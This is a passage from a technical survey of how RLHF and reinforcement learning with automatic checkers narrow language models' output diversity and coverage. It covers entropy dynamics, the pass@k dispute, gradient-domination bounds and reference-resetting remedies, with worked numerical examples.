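Minimising reverse KL to that target means maximising reward plus γ times entropy, which is preference matching when $\gamma = 1$. The paper proves that the forward KL between target and learned model shrinks as $1/n$ with $n$ comparisons, "naturally avoiding degeneracy". The theorem partly assumes this, because it requires every candidate policy's log-probabilities to lie within some $R$ of their average, which rules out probability ratios above $e^{2R}$. The near-deterministic policy that gives D once in 1.1 million responses needs an $R$ of about 7, and the bound's hidden constants depend on $R$. The theorem therefore requires full support from the target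 as well as from every candidate policy.

An entropy bonus without a reference also works poorly for language, because nonsense strings outnumber sensible ones so heavily that they would take nearly all the probability even if each had a reward 20 points lower. Xiao and colleagues therefore restrict the method to responses that resemble natural language. They fine-tuned two open models and measured the KL divergence between each model and its reward model's preferences. The divergence was 1.57 for Llama-2-7B, compared with 2.23 under standard RLHF, and 0.68 for OPT-1.3B, compared with 1.16. Some improvement is unsurprising because the method targets this mismatch, and much of it remained.

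Whether matching is desirable depends on why people disagree. A 51–49 split over tea and coffee reflects people's tastes, and a model that always picks the same drink misrepresents them. Xiao and colleagues cite disagreement rates of 37% and 23% from two studies of trained labellers. To the extent that such disagreement comes from mistakes, a model that matches it will reproduce the mistakes at the same rate.

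### Raters who like familiar text

So far, equal quality has meant equal reward. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) questions this for human ratings. On its account, people tend to prefer text that feels familiar and typical, and the reward model learns that preference along with everything else. A simple way to write this is to let the reward be $r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, with the reference's probability standing in for familiarity. The KL-penalised optimum is then proportional to

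$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1+\alpha/\beta}\,e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}.$$

Equally good responses keep their reference proportions at the optimum unless there is typicality bias, which raises those proportions to the power $1+\alpha/\beta$. Suppose A and B are equally good, the reference favours A by 5 to 3, and $\beta = 0.1$. The optimum then favours A by almost 3 to 1 if $\alpha = 0.1$, and by about 21 to 1 if $\alpha = 0.5$. Weakening the penalty by lowering $\beta$ increases the imbalance. Typicality bias can therefore explain why the optimum itself is narrower than the reference among equally good responses, which the tied-reward analysis could not. It can't explain collapse under an automatic checker, because the checker doesn't favour familiar text.

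### When concentration is right

A narrow policy is often what the user wants. If a question has one correct answer, any probability on other answers is a chance of error. Suppose a model's evidence supports a 60% chance that one answer is right and a 40% chance that another is. If the model always gives the first answer, it will be right 60% of the time, but if it samples in proportion to those chances, it will be right only 52% of the time. Randomness helps when someone draws several responses, or when the learner is still finding out which response is better. Even then, a developer who wants ten different slogans could reward the variety of the set directly, which is more reliable than hoping that enough of the reference policy's variety survives training.

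This defence works better for final answers than for whole responses. A maths problem with one answer usually has many valid solutions, and the filtered model keeps them all while always being right. If a model instead always writes the same solution, a user who asks once is no worse off, but a later training run that samples from that model will not have the other solutions in its data.

The defence also depends on the policy having settled on the right answer. Ma and colleagues tested their model on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, and found that the amount by which its confidence exceeded its accuracy rose from 0.312 to 0.362 during training. The model therefore became more certain of its wrong answers too.

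## How entropy falls during training, and what has been measured

When several correct responses tie for the highest reward, the individual updates often lead training to settle on one of them, although the objective doesn't require it. The optimum of an objective therefore can't explain every narrow policy.

### Entropy change as a covariance

Suppose a policy changes smoothly over training time $t$. Differentiating its entropy gives

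$$\frac{dH}{dt} = -\sum_y \frac{d\pi(y)}{dt}\log\pi(y) - \sum_y \frac{d\pi(y)}{dt}.$$

The last sum is zero, because the probabilities always add up to one. In the first sum, $d\pi/dt$ equals $\pi$ times $d\log\pi/dt$, which makes the sum an average under the policy. The average of $d\log\pi/dt$ alone is also zero, so what remains is a covariance:

$$\frac{dH}{dt} = -\mathrm{Cov}_{y\sim\pi}\left(\log\pi(y),\ \frac{d\log\pi(y)}{dt}\right).$$

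Entropy falls when training reinforces already likely responses at the expense of unlikely ones, and rises when training does the opposite. Deriving this requires only that every probability be positive.

To predict entropy, we also need to know which probabilities will rise. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, work this out for a policy in which each response has its own independent logit. A response's advantage $A(y)$ is its reward minus the policy's average reward. Ordinary policy-gradient training changes each logit at a rate proportional to $\pi(y)A(y)$. Natural policy gradient, a variant that measures step size by how much the distribution changes, does so at a rate proportional to $A(y)$. In the four-response example, starting from the reference, entropy changes at these rates (in nats per unit of training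 time):

| Only response with reward 1 | Natural policy gradient | Ordinary policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| A (50% likely) | −0.19 | −0.064 |
| D (1% likely) | +0.035 | +0.001 |

Rewarding a rare response, D, widens the distribution at first. With the natural gradient, entropy rises until D's probability reaches about 26%, then falls towards zero. With the ordinary gradient, the early rise is almost invisible because D's logit moves in proportion to D's small probability.

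The same factor $\pi(y)$ also makes training favour the likelier of two equally good responses. If A and B are both correct, they have the same advantage, but A's logit rises faster because A is more likely. By the time accuracy reaches 99%, exact gradient steps have moved the ratio of A's probability to B's from 5:3 to 5:1, and the ratio keeps growing as long as any wrong response has some probability left. The natural gradient would leave it at 5:3. So ordinary training can concentrate on one correct response even though its objective rewards both equally. Random sampling adds to this, since a batch that happens to contain more of one response reinforces that response more. Sampling may be why some runs in GX-Chen and colleagues' experiment ended on the number that was less likely under the base model.

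### One advantage for every token

GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt and computes

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

Every token in response $i$ then gets the same advantage, whether or not it helped make the response correct. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *STARE*, derive what this does to the entropy of the next-token distribution. If the sampled token has probability $p$, entropy at that position changes at the rate $-\hat A\,\Phi(p)$, where

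$$\Phi(p) = p(\log p + H) - \sum_v \pi_v^2(\log\pi_v + H).$$

$\Phi$ is positive for tokens above some threshold probability and negative for tokens below it. Reinforcing a likely token therefore lowers entropy, and reinforcing an unlikely one raises it. Suppressing a token has the opposite effect. If A to D were tokens, $\Phi$ would be 0.13 for A, −0.10 for B, −0.17 for C and −0.10 for D.

Frequency alone doesn't explain entropy collapse. Luo and colleagues attribute the collapse largely to frequency, since likely tokens make up most of any rewarded response, but under their own theorem the average of $\Phi$ over tokens drawn from the policy is exactly zero. In the example, A comes up half the time, and its effect exactly offsets the combined effect of the other three. If advantages were unrelated to token probability, entropy would on average stay the same, to a first approximation.

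The expected change is therefore minus the covariance between $\hat A$ and $\Phi$. Entropy falls if correct responses contain more high-probability tokens than wrong ones. With a pretrained model they usually do, because its common answers are right more often than its unusual ones. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about methods that use each batch for only one update. Such methods avoid some of the entropy loss that comes from reusing old samples, but they still lose entropy when the base model's confidence matches the rewards well. Because all tokens in a response share the same advantage, the narrowing also affects incidental wording. If correct solutions open with a common phrase slightly more often than wrong ones, training reinforces the phrase too.

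Cui and colleagues measured this covariance in a run with Qwen2.5-7B, an open model. It stayed positive throughout and followed a curve very similar to that of the entropy loss. It was also larger on prompts that the model usually answered correctly, as expected from the explanation. Their token-level figures for the first training step show that the net fall in entropy was a small difference between two large opposing effects. The half of the tokens with the highest covariance averaged 0.152, but the average over all tokens was only 0.003, so the other half must have averaged about −0.146.

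Numerical precision can affect that balance. GRPO and similar algorithms clip updates once the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one leaves a fixed range. Petrenko and colleagues prove that rounding log-probabilities to a common 16-bit format biases this ratio upwards. As a result, unlikely tokens that training is promoting reach the upper limit too early, and tokens that it is suppressing reach the lower limit too late. Both effects reduce entropy, so part of the collapse in some published runs may be a numerical artefact.

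### How early the fall comes

Cui and colleagues trained 11 open base models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on automatically checked math and coding problems. By default, they used no KL penalty or entropy bonus. In runs of 2,400 gradient steps, 73% of the drop in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 steps. By step 800, those shares had reached 94% and 93%.

They found that accuracy on held-out problems, $R$, followed the average entropy per token, $H$, along the curve

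$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b,$$

with constants $a$ and $b$ that depended on the model and the data but not on which of several reinforcement-learning algorithms they used. After fitting the curve to the first 36 steps for the Qwen2.5 models, they predicted accuracy over the next 200 steps with a typical error of 0.9% in math and 1.2% in coding. At zero entropy the curve gives a ceiling of $b - a$.

The fit shows that entropy falls as accuracy rises when nothing controls entropy. It is weaker evidence that a model must lose entropy to gain accuracy, because both quantities change quickly at first and slowly later, and many smooth curves could fit that pattern. The exponential is also hard to tell from a straight line at low entropy.

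The base model doesn't fix the ceiling either. When Cui and colleagues restricted updates on the tokens with the highest covariance, Qwen2.5-32B's average score on seven math benchmarks rose from 45.8 to 52.2. An entropy bonus that held entropy steady brought no such gain, so holding entropy steady isn't enough to raise accuracy. Cui and colleagues don't claim the law is universal, and they note that other groups saw different patterns with other starting models or with off-policy data.

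Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, measured a similar fall in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Its entropy started at about 0.25 nats per token, equivalent to 1.28 equally likely options, and dropped close to zero, mostly within 50 steps. The curve looked nearly the same whether they used each batch for one update or for eight. This seems to conflict with Petrenko and colleagues' finding that single-update training kept more entropy in most settings. Xu and colleagues gave their single-update runs a learning rate 2.8 times as high, which may explain the difference.

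*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that entropy also fell on prompts outside the training domain, though more slowly than on prompts within it. More severe entropy collapse was also associated with worse calibration, consistent with the growing overconfidence that Ma and colleagues measured.

### When entropy rises

The formulas for GRPO above treat each logit as independent. In a real network, reinforcing or suppressing one response also changes the logits of others. Petrenko and colleagues derive a more general formula that weights each pair of tokens by how closely their gradients align. When the gradients align strongly enough, the change in entropy can have the opposite sign from the one the simpler formulas predict.

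In *Cyclical Entropy Eruption*, Li, Im and Li (2026) trained models as agents that take many steps and call tools, using simulated household tasks and online shopping. Entropy first fell as the models learned to write valid tool calls. It then rose sharply, subsided and rose sharply again, in cycles that continued through training.

They trace the cycles to similarity between correct and wrong attempts. Let $g_j$ be the gradient of the log-probability of attempt $j$, and let $c_j$ be the average inner product of $g_j$ with the gradients of the whole group. One update changes the group's average log-probability at a rate proportional to $\sum_j A_j c_j$. If the wrong attempts overlap more with the group than the correct ones do, this sum is negative, and lowering the probability of wrong attempts also lowers the probability of correct ones. These correct attempts are among the policy's most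 likely outputs, so the covariance turns negative and entropy rises. The attempts then become more varied and overlap less, which lets training reinforce the correct ones until the group is too similar again. *Unintentional Unalignment* gave much the same explanation for why DPO can lower the probability of a preferred response.

During the eruptions, models repeated sentences and invented product attributes more often, and reward often stalled or fell, so the added entropy did not bring useful variety. Adding a loss term that separated the network's internal representations of right and wrong attempts raised one Llama model's success rate from 0% to 79.69%, which supports the proposed mechanism. Agent training doesn't always produce eruptions, however. Petrenko and colleagues saw entropy collapse early when they used some algorithms to train Qwen3-8B on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks that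 involve operating apps.

### Varied words and varied answers

Researchers noticed a loss of variety before automatic checkers became common. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a long-standing observation about RLHF, citing a 2024 paper by Kirk and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues' work on preference collapse. Yang and colleagues later measured a similar loss, a drop in branching factor after alignment training. These results concern how many ways a model can continue a text, and don't establish how many different things it can say or how many problems it can solve.

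Wu and colleagues measured token entropy and final-answer entropy separately by sampling 32 responses to each of a set of math questions. Two of their comparisons show how far the two measures can diverge. ProRL is a method for unusually long training runs, applied here to a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and DAPO is a variant of GRPO.

| Training recipe | Accuracy | Entropy per token | Entropy of final answers |
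|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL | 54.5% → 65.4% | 0.44 → 0.52 | 1.30 → 0.66 |
| DAPO (32B) | 43.0% → 61.3% | 0.18 → 0.29 | 1.61 → 0.61 |

Answer entropy fell partly because the models more often reached the one right answer to each question. It can't show whether the models use fewer solution methods, because two quite different solutions can end in the same number.

### Strategy collapse

*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* tries to prove that training narrows the range of methods a model uses. It defines two responses to a prompt as sharing a strategy if reinforcing one also reinforces the other, and if both react in nearly the same way to updates on every other response examined. This definition doesn't refer to what the responses mean, but it matched meaning in a test on math problems, where solutions that used the same method reinforced each other much more than solutions that used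 different methods.

The main theorem covers GRPO, DAPO and a third variant. With high probability, after a short initial period, at least $1-\zeta$ of the policy's probability on a prompt lies on a single strategy. The theorem assumes that test accuracy stays strictly between 0 and 1, and that the learning rate $\eta$ and response length $L$ satisfy $1 \ll L \ll 1/\eta \ll L^3$. A learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and responses of 1,000 tokens fit these inequalities.

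The value of $\zeta$ has to be much larger than $\sqrt\eta$, which is 0.001 in this case, so the theorem is compatible with the other strategies keeping a combined 1% of the probability. At that level, 300 samples would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

A second theorem gives the minimum number of strategies needed for a given accuracy. For $N$ problems, accuracy $P$ and at least $m$ initial strategies per problem, the minimum is of order $mN^{P-\gamma}$, where $\gamma$ is small if different problems have different answers. The paper concludes that narrowing the set of strategies must eventually make accuracy unsustainable, and uses this to explain the sudden late drops in accuracy in its experiments with Qwen and Phi models.

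That conclusion is less convincing than the result on narrowing. If strategies for different problems count separately, one strategy for each of 1,000 problems gives a total of 1,000. With the paper's conservative estimate of four methods per problem, and ignoring constants, the minimum exceeds 1,000 only when accuracy is above 80%. In Cui and colleagues' runs, accuracy also levelled off rather than crashing after entropy had collapsed.

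### The pass@k dispute

Researchers have long argued about whether training removes solutions or only makes some of them more common. The argument centers on pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled responses is correct. Averaged over a benchmark, pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, and pass@k for large $k$ estimates the share of problems the model can solve at least occasionally.

Pass@1 and pass@256 can move in opposite directions. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. After training, it solves the first 95% of the time and the second 0.05% of the time. Averaged over the two problems, pass@1 rises from 5% to about 48%, while pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 56%.

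In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that trained models were ahead with one attempt in math, coding and visual reasoning, but their base models caught up and overtook them as the number of attempts, $k$, grew. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about 9 percentage points at $k = 128$. During one training run, pass@1 on the training set rose from 26.1 to 42.5 while pass@256 declined. On AIME 2024, the trained model solved almost no problems that the base model couldn't.

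Lucky guesses explain little of the base models' lead, although a base model given hundreds of attempts may guess some answers correctly. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems that each model solved. On the GSM8K school math problems, they found at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of the base model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's 25. The pattern was the same in coding, where guesses rarely pass a full set of program tests.

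They also tested whether low entropy was the cause. When they raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. A higher temperature spreads probability over more tokens, but it doesn't restore the particular solutions that training made rare. Training with a KL penalty with coefficient 0.001 gave a much lower pass@128 than training without one.

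In 2025, ProRL argued instead that prolonged training does extend what a model can solve, especially where the base model is weak. Wu and colleagues, several of whom also worked on ProRL, tested this claim on individual questions. They gave the base model and the trained model the same number of attempts, up to 16,384 on some tasks, and counted the questions that only one model solved.

| Trained model | Gained | Lost |
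|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v1 | 36 | 163 |
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 48 | 175 |
| Nemotron-1-7B | 28 | 56 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 26 | 86 |
| Nemotron-1-14B | 8 | 23 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 16 | 23 |

Two sets of samples from the same model would also disagree on some questions, but gains and losses would be equal on average. ProRL's losses outnumber its gains by far too much to be due to chance, but the 16 against 23 split in the last row could easily be due to chance.

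The first ProRL model kept its lead over the base model on three kinds of puzzle up to the largest number of attempts tested. On hard graph colouring, ProRL solved 96% of questions in one attempt and the base model solved 12%, but both solved 100% with 2,048 attempts. Training therefore made correct answers much easier to get without changing which questions were solvable. On a task that involves counting animals' legs, ProRL solved 28% of questions with one attempt and the base model solved 4%, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL solved 30% and the base model 40%.

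Wu and colleagues also compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given solutions, using the same base model and dataset. With 256 attempts per problem on Minerva, the base model solved 63% of problems, the fine-tuned model 67% and the model trained with DAPO 55%. With one attempt, the DAPO model solved 41% and the fine-tuned model 36%. Coverage can therefore grow with further training if that training supplies solutions from outside the policy.

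Chen and colleagues accept that pass@k falls at large $k$ but dispute what this implies. If one in eight responses to a problem is correct, and that matches the true success rate, pass@256 is already practically 100%. Further training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it can still narrow the policy. They call this overtraining. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes over a set of math problems, almost all the benefit came early. Between passes 5 and 20, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

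The argument overstates how reliably a problem with one correct response among eight can be solved in 256 attempts. A problem with a true success rate of 1 in 1,000 occasionally yields a correct response among eight, but its pass@256 is only 23%. The experiments still support the main point. Some problems that the base model failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during ordinary training, though more problems went from solvable to unsolved. When Chen and colleagues updated the model only on problems with no correct response among the eight, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Wrong answers received a reward of −1, so these updates presumably work by making common wrong responses less likely, which leaves more probability for other responses.

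More recent evidence also points to a mixture of effects. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) isolated 29 GSM8K problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong before training, when it always picked the most probable token, but got right afterwards. When sampled before training, the model solved all 29 within 64 attempts, with an average success rate of 23.5% per attempt. Longer training modestly improved reasoning, but learning the expected answer format had a larger effect. GSM8K is fairly easy, so these results are only weak evidence about the hardest problems.

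Yue and colleagues' claim that trained models remain bounded by their base models is too strong, since trained models can solve some problems that their base models could not. Their measurements have held up better. Small and medium-sized open models trained with ordinary recipes usually lose more problems at large $k$ than they gain, and the size of the loss depends heavily on the recipe and on when training stops.

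### What a lost problem means

None of these experiments shows that any response has reached probability zero. If a model fails a problem in all of $n$ independent attempts, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is about $3/n$, or roughly 1 in 85 for 256 attempts and 1 in 2,700 for 8,192. Yue and colleagues also used top-p sampling at 0.95, which may have excluded solutions to which the network still gave positive probability.

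Wu and colleagues provide more direct evidence by measuring how probable DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was under the base model and under ProRL. On AIME 2024 problems that ProRL no longer solved, the reasoning's perplexity (one divided by the typical probability per token) was 1.24 under the base model and 1.39 under ProRL. A zero probability for any token would have made the perplexity infinite.

Over 1,000 tokens, this small difference makes that exact text about $10^{50}$ times less likely. The chance of solving the problem falls by much less, because many other wordings would also solve it, but even a modest drop can be enough for the problem to count as lost. If a model's success rate drops from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, a test with 8,192 attempts will find no solution 92% of the time.

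## How lost coverage slows online reinforcement learning

A drop in success rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 does more damage during training than in a test, because an online learner can hardly learn from a solution it almost never produces. In convergence proofs for online methods, this effect appears as a factor that depends on how often the current policy gives an optimal response.

### Gradient domination

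Take one prompt and a policy with an independent logit for each response. Let $V$ be the policy's average reward and $V^\star$ the highest possible reward. The derivative of $V$ with respect to the logit of response $y$ is $\pi(y)(r(y)-V)$. For the best response $y^\star$ this equals $\pi(y^\star)(V^\star - V)$, and a vector is at least as long as any of its components, so

$$\|\nabla V\| \ge \pi(y^\star)\,(V^\star - V).$$

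*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) bases its convergence proof on this inequality, which is one of a family called gradient-domination or Łojasiewicz inequalities. The gradient can vanish only at an optimal policy, so gradient ascent has no suboptimal stationary points even though $V$ isn't a concave function of the logits. But if $\pi(y^\star)$ is tiny, the gradient can be almost zero while the policy is still far from optimal. In one of the paper's examples, the rewards are 5, 4 and 4. If the policy gives the best response with probability one in a million, its expected reward is almost 1 below the optimum, yet its gradient has length at most 0.0000015.

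With rewards between 0 and 1 and a step size of 0.4, each step raises $V$ by at least a fifth of the squared gradient length. Let $c$ be the lowest probability the best response has had so far. After $t$ steps, the shortfall is at most $5/(c^2t)$. If $c$ is 1/6, this bound guarantees a shortfall of at most 0.01 after 18,000 steps. If $c$ is one in a million, the same guarantee takes 500 trillion steps.

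Mei and colleagues prove that $c$ never reaches zero, because a softmax policy gives every response positive probability and eventually converges to the best one. Formal support is therefore enough for convergence, but the guaranteed speed depends on how low the best response's probability falls during training. A uniform starting policy over $K$ responses keeps $c$ at $1/K$ or above, but this bound is tiny when $K$ is the number of possible texts.

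For problems with many states, *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) gives a version of the inequality whose factor is the lowest probability that the policy gives the best action in any state, so one badly covered state weakens the inequality for the whole problem. *Beyond Softmax and Entropy* (2026) proves a similar inequality for other ways of turning scores into probabilities, which requires the reference policy's probabilities to stay above a positive minimum.

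### Coverage collapse

A base model with good coverage might seem to guarantee a reasonable $c$. Huang, Jiang and colleagues show that it doesn't, using a bandit, a problem with a single decision. They fix a target accuracy $\epsilon$ of at most 1/64 and build the following responses:

| Response | Reward | Probability under the base model |
|---|---|---|
| The best one | 1 | 1/6 |
| A runner-up | $1-3\epsilon$ | 1/3 |
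| About $1/\epsilon$ worthless ones | 0 | 1/2 in total |

The base model's response coverage is 6. Training uses plain policy gradient (REINFORCE) with exact gradients and a separate logit for each response, so neither sampling noise nor interference between responses can cause problems.

Suppose $\epsilon = 0.001$. The average reward starts at about 0.5, so the best response and the runner-up are both about 0.5 better than average. The runner-up is twice as likely as the best response, so its logit rises twice as fast. The worthless responses' logits hardly move, since each has a probability of 0.0005. Because probabilities sum to 1, the runner-up's rise puts downward pressure on all the others. The best response's probability still rises slightly at first, then falls along with those of the worthless responses. Average reward keeps rising because most of the runner-up's gain comes from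 worthless responses. Once the runner-up dominates, the best response is only 0.003 better than average, and the gradient multiplies that small advantage by a small probability.

The theorem says that response coverage, which should be small, climbs to between $\tfrac17 e^{1/(4\sqrt\epsilon)}$ and $3e^{1/(4\sqrt\epsilon)}$ before the policy gets within $\epsilon$ of the optimum, and that reward rises throughout this collapse. With learning rate $\alpha$, getting there takes at least $e^{1/(4\sqrt\epsilon)}/(630\,\alpha\sqrt\epsilon)$ steps. Without a KL penalty, the minimum is $\frac{2}{315\alpha}e^{1/(16\epsilon)}$. At the largest learning rate the theorem allows, 0.2, these formulas give:

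| Target $\epsilon$ | Best response's lead | Minimum steps with a KL penalty | Minimum steps without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 1 | 17 |
| 0.001 | 0.003 | 681 | 4 × 10²⁵ |
| 0.0001 | 0.0003 | 57 billion | about 10²⁷⁰ |

The growth is exponential, but at a target of 0.01 the theorem proves next to nothing.

A KL penalty towards the base model doesn't remove the exponential slowdown. For training to end within $\epsilon$ of the optimum, the penalty's coefficient $\beta$ can be at most about $2.2\epsilon$, or 0.0022 in the middle row. If the best response has fallen to a thousandth of its base probability, a penalty of that strength gives it a bonus worth 0.015 in reward, and the gradient again multiplies the bonus by the response's small probability. The penalised optimum is good, since it gives the best response twice as often as the runner-up, but training is slow to reach it.

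Best-of-$N$ sampling avoids this problem because it always draws from the base model. If an optimal response has probability $p$, then $N$ draws all miss it with probability $(1-p)^N$, which is at most $1/(pN)$. Averaged over prompts, the failure chance is at most $C_{\text{base}}/N$, where $C_{\text{base}}$ is the base model's response coverage. By this bound, 600 draws are enough to bring the failure chance in the bandit down to 1%, though 26 actually suffice. The drawback is that every answer requires $N$ draws and a way to score them.

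Li, Wei and colleagues (2021) had already found an exponential lower bound for policy gradient in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*. Their example is a chain of decisions with at most three actions each, again with exact gradients and a uniform starting policy. Learning in a later state has to wait for earlier ones, and the time it takes is at least of the order of the time two states back raised to the power 1.5. Ignoring constants, 1,000 steps in one state becomes about 32,000 two states later and 5.6 million two states after that. The bandit has only one decision, so such delays can't explain its slowness.

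### Resetting the reference

Huang, Jiang and colleagues propose a remedy that they call approximate policy mirror descent. At the start of each round, the latest policy $\pi_t$ becomes the reference. The learner then trains towards

$$\pi_t^\star(y) \propto \pi_t(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

the optimum of the KL-penalised objective with that reference, and the result starts the next round. The penalty can be strong, because no single round has to go far.

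If every round were exact, $t$ rounds would produce a policy proportional to $\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{t\,r(y)/\beta}$, with a shortfall of at most $\beta\log C_{\text{base}}/t$. The same policy is optimal for a fixed reference with the penalty weakened to $\beta/t$, so resets change how training reaches this policy but not the policy itself. Suppose D is the only correct response in the four-response example and $\beta = 1$. Its probability rises from 1% to 2.7%, 6.9%, 17%, 36% and 60% over five rounds. After ten rounds it is 99.6%, the same as with the original reference and $\beta = 0.1$.

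Each exact round adds $r(y)/\beta$ to the logit of $y$, regardless of the probability of $y$. This natural policy gradient step lacks the factor $\pi(y)$ that slowed learning of the best response in the bandit. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $\beta = 1$, solving the bandit takes about 460 exact rounds.

Real rounds are inexact, and errors accumulate. The main theorem covers $T$ rounds in which every policy gives every response positive probability and

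$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{t+1}\,\|\,\pi_t^\star) \le \frac{1}{64\,C_{\text{base}}\,T^2\log(eT)}.$$

The final shortfall is then at most $\beta\log(2C_{\text{base}})/T$. For at least a fraction $1 - 1/(2\sqrt{\log(eT)})$ of prompts, every policy during training gives optimal responses at least half as often as the base model does.

With $C_{\text{base}} = 6$, $\beta = 1$ and a target of 0.01, the theorem requires 249 rounds, each accurate to about 6 billionths of a nat, and guarantees that coverage is preserved on about 80% of prompts. The tolerance is this strict because reverse KL penalizes dropping a rare response very little. An error of $k$ nats can reduce the square root of the optimal responses' probability by up to $\sqrt k$. Over $T$ rounds the reduction can reach $T\sqrt k$, so $k$ has to be well below that probability divided by $T^2$.

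For an actual algorithm, Huang, Jiang and colleagues analyse PPO-NoClip, a simplified PPO without clipping. In each round it samples one batch from the latest policy and takes many gradient steps on it, reweighting each response by how much its probability has changed. The result assumes a softmax-linear policy, in which a response's logit is a weighted sum of fixed features, and a reward that is linear in the same features. Let $B$ be the largest feature length times the length of the reward's weight vector. With $\beta = B$, the total number of gradient steps is of order

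$$\frac{C_{\text{base}}\,B^3}{\epsilon^3},$$

up to logarithms, and the number of samples is larger by roughly the number of features. The strong penalty makes each round tractable. A version of gradient domination still governs progress, but its factor now compares the current policy with the round's own target, which is nearby. That ratio never exceeds $e^4$, or about 55.

This bound is polynomial, whereas the one for plain policy gradient is exponential, but the exponential is larger only when $\epsilon$ is very small. Even at $\epsilon = 0.0001$, the formula for PPO-NoClip gives about $2\times10^{13}$ steps in the bandit, more than the 57 billion that penalised policy gradient provably needs. The simulation is more informative at ordinary accuracies. In a milder bandit, with rewards of 1 and 0.8 for the top two responses, policy gradient with a fixed reference first reached an average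 reward of 0.99 after 7,364 steps. Resetting the reference every 100 steps cut this to 2,911, and resetting it every 10 steps cut it to 520.

The paper proves similar guarantees for methods that fit log-probability ratios to rewards by least squares, including a simplified version of the method used to train the Kimi models. It also warns that online DPO with a fixed reference is prone to coverage collapse, because its objective has the same solution as the KL-penalised objective. That suspicion is reasonable, but the shared solution doesn't prove it, because collapse depends on the path training takes to that solution. Whether clipping without a KL penalty can preserve coverage is an open question.

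### From the bandit to language models

In this bandit, the stalled policy loses very little reward on the prompt itself. It already earns $1-3\epsilon$, so the very long waits in the table are for the last 0.003 or 0.0003 of reward. When the runner-up is clearly worse, as in the simulation, the policy loses more reward during the plateau, but the plateau ends after a few thousand steps. When training a large model, the collapse would do real harm if the learned reward understated the best response's lead, or if a later stage of training depended on that response.

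The construction also depends on graded rewards. With a checker that gives 0 or 1, the average reward on a prompt is the probability of an optimal response, so reward and coverage on that prompt have to improve together. Coverage can still collapse across prompts. In the earlier example of two problems whose pass@1 and pass@256 moved in opposite directions, average reward rose while response coverage worsened from 20 to about 1,000. But exact gradients with separate logits would have improved results on both problems. A loss like this has to come from shared parameters or sampling noise, which the theorem excludes by design. The pass@k losses that Yue and colleagues measured under automatic checkers are therefore evidence of a related problem with a different cause.

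Evidence on resets in practice is mixed. Huang, Jiang and colleagues cite ProRL, whose developers reset the reference because the penalty towards a fixed one had come to dominate the loss and slow training. Yet in Wu and colleagues' comparison, the first ProRL model lost the ability to answer far more questions than it gained. This result is compatible with the theorem, which requires a strong penalty and nearly exact optimization in each round, whereas common recipes take one to four gradient steps per batch and often have no penalty at all. But resetting the reference is not a safeguard by itself. The end-to-end guarantees also treat a response as a single unit and keep the features fixed, and probability ratios over whole responses can be far larger in a real network.

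### The coverage profile

Response coverage is an average of reciprocals, so a few prompts that the model almost never answers correctly can dominate it. Suppose a model answers 99% of prompts correctly half the time and the remaining 1% once in a billion attempts. Its response coverage is about 10 million, so the rule $C/N$ gives about 100,000 for best-of-100, which is too large to be useful. Best-of-100 actually fails on only about 1% of prompts.

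The coverage profile that Chen, Huang and colleagues measured handles this case better. For a comparator $\pi$ and a model $\hat\pi$, it is

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi) = \Pr_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\hat\pi(y)} \ge N\right].$$

If the comparator is the model filtered to correct answers, the ratio on each prompt is one divided by the model's success rate, and the profile at $N = 100$ is 1%. A small profile is provably necessary and sufficient for best-of-$N$ to succeed. With a number of samples proportional to $N$, the shortfall from the comparator is of the same order as $\mathrm{Cov}_N$. A small profile is necessary only for worst-case rewards, since a text can be rare while other wordings earn just as much.

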